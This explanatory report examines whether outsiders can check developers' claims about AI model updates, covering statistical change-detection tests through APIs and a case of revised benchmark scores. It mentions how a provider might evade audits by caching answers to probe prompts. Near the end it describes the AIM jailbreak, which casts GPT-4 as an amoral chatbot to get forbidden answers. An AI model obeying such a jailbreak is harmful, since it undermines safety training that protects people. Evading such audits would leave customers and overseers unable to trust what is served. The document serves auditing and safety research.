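# Can outsiders verify what a developer says a model update changed?

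## What an update notice claims and what outsiders can see

An update notice is a developer's public description of a change to an AI model. It can be a line in a changelog, a paragraph of release notes, part of a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards) or a filing to a regulator. Businesses use these notices to decide whether to retest products they have built on the model. Researchers and governments check them for signs that the model has become safer or more dangerous. Usually only the developer has had access to the internals of both the old and new versions, so everyone else starts from the developer's description.

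### What a developer serves, and under what name

A deployed language model consists of weights and a serving system. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and fine-tuning, which is further training, changes them. The serving system is everything between the weights and the user: the system prompt (instructions the developer places before the user's text), default settings, safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, routing that picks which model handles a request, and the software that runs the weights. An update is any change to what users receive under a model's name, and a developer can make one in either part. For example, a developer can make a model refuse more by fine-tuning it, adding a line to the system prompt or tightening a classifier, and the user sees a refusal in each case.

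Most business customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), where their software sends text to a named model and gets an answer. Some names are aliases, which the developer can switch to a different model. Others are pinned versions, which traditionally include a date and should keep referring to the same model for as long as they exist.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that the developer can point to a different model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 as a fixed snapshot. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and promises only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". OpenAI pointed its alias chat-latest to a new model four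 times between late June and late November 2026. The entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* are nearly identical and don't describe what changed. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, the developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single snapshot under the undated name gpt-6-astra.

Pinning a model identifier also doesn't fix everything that affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic undertakes not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but warns in the same guide that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing each next word) can change. It says a customer who notices odd behaviour on a previously stable identifier is most likely seeing one of these changes. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an encoding fault that had degraded how both models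 understood images, without changing their names. It did announce the fix, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

### Five claims in two sentences

Suppose a developer publishes this release note:

> Version 2.1 refuses more requests for cyberattack help. Nothing else has changed.

The note is invented, but many real ones are just as short. It states or assumes five different claims, and evidence that would settle one may be useless for another.

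| Kind of claim | Where it appears in the invented note | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity: "this version has not changed" | Implied: 2.0 stays as it was for customers who keep it, and 2.1 stays as released | Proof that the weights and serving system are the same from one day to the next | A reliable difference in behaviour under one name |
| Content: "we changed X" | The developer altered how the model handles cyberattack requests | The altered part itself, before and after, whether weights, prompt or classifier | Records or files that show no such alteration |
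| Completeness: "we changed nothing else" | "Nothing else has changed" | A full comparison of both versions, serving system included | One unannounced difference |
| Effect: "the change makes the model safer, or better, in this respect" | "Refuses more requests" | Tests of both versions on a fair sample of such requests | The same tests, with no rise in refusals |
| Correspondence: "the version that was tested is the version being served" | Implied as soon as the developer publishes a refusal score for 2.1 | A link between the tested weights and settings and those in service | Proof that the tested weights or settings differ from those in service |

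The effect claim is the easiest to check because it specifies a behaviour and a direction of change. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines verifiable claims as statements that evidence can bear on and that are precise enough to be proved false. Notices vary a lot by that standard. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would cut teaser phrases from the ends of answers, and quoted several, including "You'll never believe…". Anyone with both versions could count those phrases. Two months later, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant improved "response style and quality". It is hard to imagine anyone refuting that, although OpenAI also promised fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers in the same entry.

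Even the invented note gives no figure for the rise in refusals and doesn't define a cyberattack request. A model that turned away every security professional but still helped an attacker who rephrased the question would refuse more requests, yet it would arguably be less useful and no safer. So an outsider can confirm that refusals rose and still not know whether the model is safer, which is what most readers would take the note to mean.

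Outsiders may also see an update's effect without knowing what the developer changed. A rise in refusals, for example, could mean that the developer retrained the model or put a stricter filter in front of it. The difference matters to customers because a filter can be removed overnight, and to researchers because a filter leaves the model's underlying ability unchanged.

Outsiders can refute the completeness claim with one counterexample, but they cannot confirm it however many matching answers they collect, because nobody can try every possible input. The claim "Nothing else has changed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the developer made no other edit, which it should be able to check in its own records. It could also mean that nothing else behaves differently, which is a much stronger claim because fine-tuning a model to refuse cyberattack requests alters weights that it also uses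 to answer questions about cooking or tax.

Developers may not know everything that an update changes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI described an update to GPT-4o as improving memory and problem-solving and making the model more proactive in conversation. Four days later it withdrew the update because the model had become overly agreeable. In June 2025 it rolled back an update to o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of answers, less than a week after releasing it, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI need not have been dishonest in either case, since it did not know, or had not grasped, everything that its change had done. In August 2024 it had told users that it would like to explain exactly how a new GPT-4o differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. A developer can therefore sincerely claim that a notice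 lists every change and be wrong, so evidence of its good faith does little to show that the list is complete.

The same asymmetry applies to a claim that a model has not changed. Testing such a claim through an API also requires statistics, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and an unchanged model can give two different answers to the same question.

Correspondence is easy to overlook because developers rarely state it. OpenAI came close to stating it in June 2025, when it released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer before answering. In the release notes, OpenAI referred readers to o3's system card instead of a separate safety report, explaining that both use the same underlying model. The two may well share weights, but that does not establish whether o3's safety results carry over to a model with more time to reason.

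### Levels of access

How much of an update notice outsiders can check depends on their access to the model. Every user has at least black-box access, which lets them send queries and read the text of the answers.

Grey-box access adds some numerical output, usually log probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each position it assigns a probability to every candidate. The log probability is the logarithm of that number, and it can reveal shifts that don't show in the text. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the answer will nearly always still be "Yes", but the log probability moves from about −0.105 to −0.163. API customers get this access only if the developer offers it, and OpenAI does not offer it for GPT-6 Astra. Developers have a security reason to withhold log probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026)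 point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

White-box access means access to the weights and to the model's internal activity. Someone who holds the weights of both 2.0 and 2.1 can subtract one from the other and see whether anything moved. The public has this for models whose weights the developer publishes, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For the leading commercial models, normally only the developer does. Weights alone still leave open why they changed, which is where training records come in: the data, the settings and the saved intermediate versions. With those an investigator could establish that the developer really did train 2.1 on cyberattack refusals, and on what else. The usual holder of weights and records together is again the developer, as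 *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes in its scheme for investigating AI incidents. In that scheme the typical outside regulator, arriving after the fact, has black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation for anything deeper. (The paper also uses "grey-box" in another sense, for a business that holds the logs and prompts of a model it has deployed but not its internals.)

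The last level of access is being inside the company. Weights handed over on a disk might not be the ones on the servers, but a person inside can see what the servers load, read the configuration of the classifiers and the router, and question the engineers. Employees have this access, as do auditors the company invites and, in some places, officials with legal powers of inspection.

Most professional evaluators are much nearer the bottom of this range than the top. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of frontier models often get only black-box access, limited information that they frequently cannot verify, and days instead of weeks. Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of access for evaluators and suggest that the lowest, black-box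 queries with minimal information, might suit a minor update to an existing model. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce effort, but it is close to circular for checking an update notice, because the notice will often be the main evidence that the update is minor.

Outsiders also need access to the old version. To check whether 2.1 refuses more than 2.0, they need 2.0, or at least good records of its answers. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after newer ones supersede it, so that others can repeat the tests. In March 2026 OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and moved existing conversations to their successors. API customers often keep access to an old model for longer, so they may still be able to compare versions when ordinary users no longer can.

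### How many published claims an outsider can check

In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only what the developer had released alongside each claim. Chaudhury scored the claims on a rubric built for the study, with six fields about whether someone else could reproduce the claim. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incompletely described, or readers lacked access to the context in which the developer ran the evaluation.

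The invented release note would probably fail in all of these ways. "More requests" is ambiguous, the developer describes no test, and the requests it used are presumably private. The developer could easily fix the first two problems by wording the claim more clearly and describing the test procedure. Giving outsiders access to the requests is harder, because publishing a set of cyberattack requests lets other people train or tune against it.

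The 21% calls for caution because the study is a small proof of concept and covers developers' disclosures in general, not update notices in particular. A claim that nobody can verify may also still be true. In a second study from 2026, *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 model cards (short descriptions that accompany published models) on the hosting site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no substantiation. The 38.1% is higher than the first study's 21%, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap means little. The breakdown by category is more useful. Among safety claims, only 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated, the worst result of any category. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026),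 which argues for a rule at one of the field's main conferences, likewise holds that reproducibility fails most where a claim has the greatest consequences. The claim that a model "refuses more requests for cyberattack help" is one of these high-consequence claims.

### The Astra scores

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows that outsiders can do little with a number, even one precise to a decimal place. The company published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took it down, and put it back later that afternoon with some evaluation scores changed. The Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from copies in an internet archive. Some figures had changed again by the next day.

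| Score | First version | Republished version | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (hard mathematics), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench (cybersecurity), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

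Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6% throughout, so its lead over both other models looked larger for a few hours. Other edits made Astra look weaker by comparison, raising two Anthropic models' scores on a healthcare test by between one and two points and its predecessor's score on ExploitBench.

OpenAI told Forlini that it could not disclose why it had taken the page down, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. It said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the scaffold (the software around the model during a test) and the particular run. It also said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of what the available model could do. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by such late adjustments.

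The explanation is plausible, but an outsider cannot test it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card omits even the number of items in the hallucination test. With around 100 independent items, the gap between 4.2% and 2% would be smaller than one standard error, and chance could easily produce it. With 1,000 items, the gap would be nearly three standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation. Among the causes OpenAI listed, a second run of the same model would introduce only noise, but a different checkpoint has different weights, which raises the question of which checkpoint customers got.

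OpenAI said it was looking into restoring GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score of 5.5% because the 11.5% score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The correspondence claim was therefore false for the 11.5% score, and someone with access to OpenAI's internal records had to disclose this. Meta faced a similar complaint in 2025 over reports that it had published Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model. Meta denied it, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results had been "fudged".

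Test conditions can change a score by far more than a few points. OpenAI's draft for journalists listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, as 98.6%, and the live announcement listed it as 99.99%. The Arc Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, independently measured 99.9% when it gave the model a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use during the task). Astra scored 63% with the standard harness. OpenAI did state that its scores were the maximum at any level of effort, and it included footnotes on individual tests. Chen would like developers to also report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a published score.

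## Testing through an API whether a model changed

Anyone with an API key can test the claim that a model version has not changed (a continuity claim). The tester sends some prompts, stores the answers, sends the same prompts a month later and checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Let P be the probability of each possible answer to each prompt in the first month, called the distribution of answers, and let Q be the distribution in the second. The continuity claim is the hypothesis that P = Q, and strong evidence against that hypothesis refutes the claim.

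Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) formulated the problem this way in *Model Equality Testing*. If the developer has published the weights, the tester can run them on a trusted machine at any time, even after the update, and use the answers as P. For a closed model, P must come from answers collected before the update.

A test's significance level is the share of unchanged models that it wrongly flags as changed. The tester sets this level in advance, usually at 5% or 1%. The test's power is the share of changed models that it catches, which depends on the size of the change and the number of answers. A test with low power will usually find no change whether or not the model has changed, so that result means little until somebody has measured the power.

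### Why identical requests get different answers

Part of the variation in an unchanged model's answers is deliberate. The model computes a score zᵢ for each candidate token i, and the serving software picks a token at random with probability

> p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that API customers can often choose. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities apply. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token takes nearly all the probability and the randomness from sampling disappears.

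The rest of the variation is accidental and remains even at zero temperature. A server processes requests from many customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different scores. Successive requests may also run on different kinds of hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, and the log probability of each possible next token fluctuated around its own average. A tester therefore has to compare averages over many requests.

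### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare the text of the answers. In their main experiments they take 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from both sides, up to 50 tokens long. They then line up pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the Hamming kernel, k. If nothing has changed, an old answer should match a new answer about as well as it matches another old one. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far that fails:

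> MMD = E[k(old, old′)] + E[k(new, new′)] − 2·E[k(old, new)]

Here E is the average over pairs. For example, suppose a prompt has a one-token answer, either "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Two answers from the old model agree 82% of the time, two from the new model 74.5%, and one from each 78%. The MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.745 − 2 × 0.78 = 0.005, compared with zero if P = Q.

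Even when P = Q, a small sample will give a nonzero MMD by chance. The tester can use a permutation test to find out how large a value chance can produce. The tester pools all the answers, shuffles them into two random piles, recalculates the MMD and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original one, the tester rejects P = Q at the 5% level.

In simulations on five open-weight models, the test had a median power of 77.4% with ten answers per prompt. The changes were watermarking, which marks a model's output so that the host can recognise it later, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. The test's power was much lower for the mildest quantization, from 32 bits to 16. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on programming data and tested it on Wikipedia passages. The test detected the change more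 than half the time after only 42 training steps, so someone checking a continuity claim doesn't have to guess which subject the developer trained on.

In the summer of 2024 they ran the test on 31 endpoints from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that would alter the answers. One of the two, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

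Later researchers found the test less dependable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that its power to detect quantization of a smaller model was below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, which is no better than flagging models at random. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and concluded that differences in inference software can produce false results. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the Hamming test rejected a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to about 21%. The test correctly detected a difference in outputs, but few customers would call this a different model.

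### Checking against a trusted copy

Zhu and colleagues' own test needs only one API call per prompt. The tester draws 100 answers to the same prompt from a local copy of the model, scores each answer by where its tokens fall in the local model's ranking of likely tokens, and finds where the API's answer ranks among the hundred. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, measures any departure from an even spread. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes the test hard for a provider to recognise. The test beat the Hamming test in most comparisons, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models. It also requires a local copy, so it can't check a closed model.

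*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses the developer's own API as the trusted copy to test relays (companies that resell access to other developers' models). The tester asks five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or a colour, 50 times each. Models tend to favour certain answers, so the frequencies work as a fingerprint. A chi-squared test compares the frequencies on each question, and a formula then combines the five results. Across 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the evidence on average distinguished all 240 possible substitutions from honest service, even between successive versions such as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

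A customer could use this method to check whether a model has changed by comparing the developer's API this month with a fingerprint from last month. But Miao and colleagues tested whole-model substitutions, and the method may miss a light fine-tune that doesn't change, for example, which colour the model names as its favourite. They also found that a different system prompt or sampling setting can trigger a false alarm.

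### Comparing log probabilities

A small change in a model is hard to detect from its answers alone. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.85, a tester who sees only the answers needs roughly 700 from each version to detect the shift 80% of the time. With log probabilities, the tester can detect the same shift with a handful of requests if the noise is small enough.

Chauvin and colleagues built their method, logprob tracking, on this difference. The tester sends the letter "x" and requests a single token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. (APIs that offer these usually return between 5 and 20.) The tester repeats the request, ten times per period in the laboratory experiments, and averages the log probability of each token. Sometimes a token drops off the list in one reply. The tester then fills the gap with the lowest value in that reply,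 since the true value cannot be higher. The test statistic is the average gap between the two periods:

> S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens seen. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

Fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, so nearly any prompt, even a single letter, will reveal the change. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than "x".

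### Inputs where two tokens tie

Most APIs return no log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same research group, gets similar sensitivity from text alone. Its method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), uses prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely to come next.

Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each comes up half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a model that used to give either answer now almost always gives the same one. If one token had scored much higher from the start, the model would have chosen it every time at the low temperature, before and after the update, and the tester would have seen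 no change.

The paper proves that this split is sharp. For a small change in the weights, the power of the best possible test depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio, which simplifies to

> SNR² = Var(δ) / T²

Here δ is the rate at which each token's score moves as the weights change, and the variance is taken over tokens, weighted by their probability. If a single token leads, its probability goes to 1 as T falls, and the variance shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio goes to zero. If tokens tie for the lead, the variance settles at a fixed value while T² keeps shrinking, so the ratio grows without limit, unless the update moves all the tied scores by exactly the same amount, which almost never happens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call this a phase transition, since near zero temperature a small change is either almost undetectable or extremely easy to detect, depending on whether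 the prompt produces a tie.

Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should be extremely rare because scores can take any value. This is probably because computers round the scores and because accidental noise from batching and hardware can put either of two nearly tied options first. Noise that interferes with other tests therefore helps this one.

To set up B3IT, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends each of these prompts fifty more times to get a baseline. To check for a change later, the tester sends five of the prompts three times each. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in only one of the two samples counts as a change. With a single prompt and two equally likely answers, this version would give a false alarm about one time in four,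 because all three later requests would return the same answer. The experiments instead average the difference in answer frequencies over the five prompts.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues looked for suitable prompts on 131 commercial endpoints. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% at best. They chose cheap endpoints, so the result is weak evidence about the most expensive models. A prompt that ties on one model is no more likely than any other prompt to tie on a different model, so the tester has to search again after a model is replaced, at a cost of about half a cent.

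### How small a change the tests catch

Comparing the methods requires models with known changes of known size. TinyChange, a benchmark from the logprob tracking paper, consists of 58 altered versions of an open-weight model. Some are fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations for between 1 and 512 steps. Others have a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added. The logprob tracking study applied the benchmark to five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The B3IT study applied it to nine models with up to 9 billion parameters and included some even smaller changes. The score is the AUC, which measures how well a test separates changed from unchanged models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

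| Test | What the tester reads | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra questions from MMLU, a knowledge benchmark | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT (later version of TinyChange) | One token of text | about 0.9 | $2.2 |

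The methods differ more on small changes than they do on average. Logprob tracking reliably detected the removal of one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the removal of one in sixteen and model equality testing required the removal of half. B3IT still scored 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning. The best competing method that uses only text, a zero-temperature version of model equality testing, scored 0.88 overall but cost $67 a year.

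The yearly costs all use the same GPT-4.1 prices, but they cover different numbers of requests. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so ten fresh samples take ten hours to collect, while B3IT's $2.2 pays for all 15 of its requests every hour. Both sums are trivial for a business that depends on a model. By contrast, DailyBench, a 2025 project that ran a conventional benchmark on five models four times a day, shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

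All the methods struggled to detect LoRA fine-tuning, which adds a low-rank matrix to the existing weights instead of altering all of them freely. In a small Qwen model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step. Matching the distance of one ordinary step took 256 LoRA steps.

Chauvin and colleagues explain this with linear algebra. Any matrix of weight changes is a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, …, in decreasing order, and its overall size is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …). A LoRA update of rank k can contain only k patterns (TinyChange uses rank 8). Even if it copies the strongest k perfectly, its size is √(σ₁² + … + σₖ²), which is smaller than the size of the full change.

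Tests can still detect some LoRA updates. TinyChange trains at a very low learning rate, so each step changes the model only slightly. Zhu and colleagues used rank-64 LoRA with a learning rate a hundred times higher, and their rank-based test detected the change within the first pass through 500 training examples. A light LoRA update could escape these tests, but one heavy enough to change behaviour much probably would not. Nobody has measured this on models as large as those leading developers serve.

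### What monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to monitor 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They needed a much stricter threshold than in the laboratory, because an hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. They flagged a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.0. A value of 1.0 means token probabilities had shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the monitoring would have missed many of the small changes that the method catches in TinyChange.

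Even so, they found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where a customer might expect the most stability because the weights are public and fixed. That share partly reflects which endpoints they monitored. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure made up about a quarter of the monitoring time and accounted for three of the changes, one of them on xAI's Grok 4. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no suspected changes in a combined total of almost seven years of monitoring. This is about as much evidence as an outsider can gather to support a claim that a model has not changed, and it rules out only large changes.

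The researchers wrote to some providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The causes remain unknown. A new version of the inference software, a different type of chip and a retrained model can all produce the same alarm. On one endpoint at the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed. This was probably a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

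Chauvin and colleagues don't see this ambiguity as much of a flaw. They think providers should disclose every systematic change in the outputs, because any such change can spoil an experiment or break a product. That is a reasonable position for users, but detecting a change doesn't establish whether a developer has broken a narrower promise. Anthropic's promise about its model identifiers, for example, doesn't cover the router, the classifiers or the sampling logic, so a test could raise an alarm on a Claude model even if Anthropic had kept that promise.

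The B3IT study monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A change counted as lasting only if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least as long. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the logprob study, but the two studies used different endpoints, dates and thresholds. One of the eight changes had a public explanation.

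### A changelog entry confirmed from outside

On 29 January 2026, Together AI announced in its changelog that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. It described this and a second redirect as "same-lineage upgrades with compatible behavior". Chauvin and colleagues were using B3IT to monitor the old model name, and they matched one of the eight changes they detected to this changelog entry.

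This confirms the entry's claim that the model behind the old name changed, but not that the replacement is Ministral, because B3IT shows only that the answers differ from the baseline. The weights of both models are public, so a tester could check the replacement by running Ministral locally and using model equality testing or the rank-based test to compare its answers with those under the old name. The tester could also have compared the two names on Together AI, but only for four weeks, because the company removed Ministral from its shared service on 25 February.

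The statement about compatible behaviour is an effect claim, and the alarm has no bearing on it. B3IT can react to a single step of fine-tuning, so it would probably have raised an alarm however compatible the new model was. B3IT's developers call Ministral "entirely different" from the old model. According to its *Deprecations* page, Together AI redirects a name only if prompting patterns and evaluation results stay similar, among other conditions. It treats a release with a materially different output style or verbosity as a new model, which customers must select themselves. A customer could test the redirect against this policy by running the same evaluations on both models. Together AI gives three days' notice of a redirect and keeps the old version available on dedicated hardware, so customers can still compare the models afterwards if they pay for that hardware.

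It was also an easy case, because replacing a whole model is the largest change a provider can make. The researchers looked for an explanation after the test had flagged the change. Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar swap, but Together AI's changelog is weak evidence of what other companies did. The remaining five changes are unexplained, and nobody knows how many changes the test missed.

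### Baselines and blocked access

A customer who becomes suspicious in June cannot sample a closed model as it was in May. With open weights, the tester can rebuild the baseline at any time, but must reproduce the provider's settings and software closely enough to avoid false alarms like the missing space. The practical solution is for researchers or customers to monitor important models all the time and publish the records, since logprob tracking and B3IT cost so little.

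Providers can also make testing harder. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, but only 164 of them (23%) returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which raised the price of a one-token test. B3IT doesn't need log probabilities, but it does need access to the first token, so it failed on OpenAI's gpt-oss models at Amazon Bedrock, which hides the reasoning that comes before the answer.

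A provider trying to deceive testers could recognise the letter "x" and answer it from stored results, or send only some requests to the new model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that storing answers at scale would take too much memory and that getting caught would do more damage than an undisclosed update. The risk of getting caught may deter a company with a reputation to protect. Schemes such as TOPLOC, in which the provider supplies evidence of which model produced each answer, would be harder to fool but depend on the provider's cooperation.

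These tests can miss changes even when the provider is honest. Sending a model one letter and reading one token of its reply detects changes that affect its output across all prompts. It would miss a setting that only shortens long answers, or a new classifier that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. If the developer in the invented release note had made version 2.1 stricter by adding such a classifier, the model's answer to "x" would be the same as before.

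## Testing through an API what changed

A tester can use the API to detect that a model has changed and to help work out how. If the developer has announced a change, the tester can measure it directly. To check the invented release note's claim that version 2.1 refuses more requests for cyberattack help, the tester sends such requests to 2.0 and 2.1 and counts the refusals. To find unannounced changes, the tester sends both versions a wide mix of prompts and looks for patterns in how the answers differ.

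These methods measure behaviour, so they can directly test claims about an update's effects, but can test claims about its content only indirectly. For example, if refusals don't rise after an update meant to increase them, the developer may still have retrained the model without getting the intended effect.

### Comparing refusal rates

Suppose version 2.0 refuses 80% of cyberattack requests and version 2.1 refuses 90%. The number of prompts that a tester must send to each version to detect the rise is roughly

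> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to a power of 80%. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two counts. For a rise from 80% to 90%, n is about 200. For a rise from 98% to 99%, it is about 2,300.

Confirming a drop from 2% to 1% in the share of requests that a model helps with takes nearly twelve times as many prompts as confirming a drop from 20% to 10%, though both updates halve the share. This is a problem for outside testers because leading models probably already refuse most blatant requests, so their developers will often be claiming the smaller kind of improvement.

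The formula assumes that the two sets of answers are independent. A tester who sends the same prompts to both versions can use fewer prompts by analyzing only those on which the versions differ. If 2.1 refuses everything that 2.0 refused plus another 10% of the prompts, about 80 prompts are enough. All 80 have to be different, because sending eight prompts ten times each would measure the refusal rate on those eight quite precisely but reveal little about any others.

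### Choosing the prompts and labelling the answers

A larger sample makes the result more precise, but only for the kind of prompt in the sample. If the tester sends only blatantly harmful requests, both versions may refuse nearly all of them, and the update will seem to have done nothing. Refusals of borderline requests might rise sharply. Refusals might also rise sharply for security professionals' questions about defending their own networks, but that would count against the update.

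In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. By the formula above, detecting a drop of that size takes about 65 prompts per version, so 100 was enough.

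They then put the same questions inside AIM, a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. With AIM, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. The update had made GPT-4 stricter on both measures, but anyone who saw only the 5% on the plain questions would badly underestimate what the June version would still answer. GPT-3.5's answer rate rose from 2% to 8% on the plain questions and fell from 100% to 96% with the jailbreak, although neither shift is clearly larger than chance could produce.

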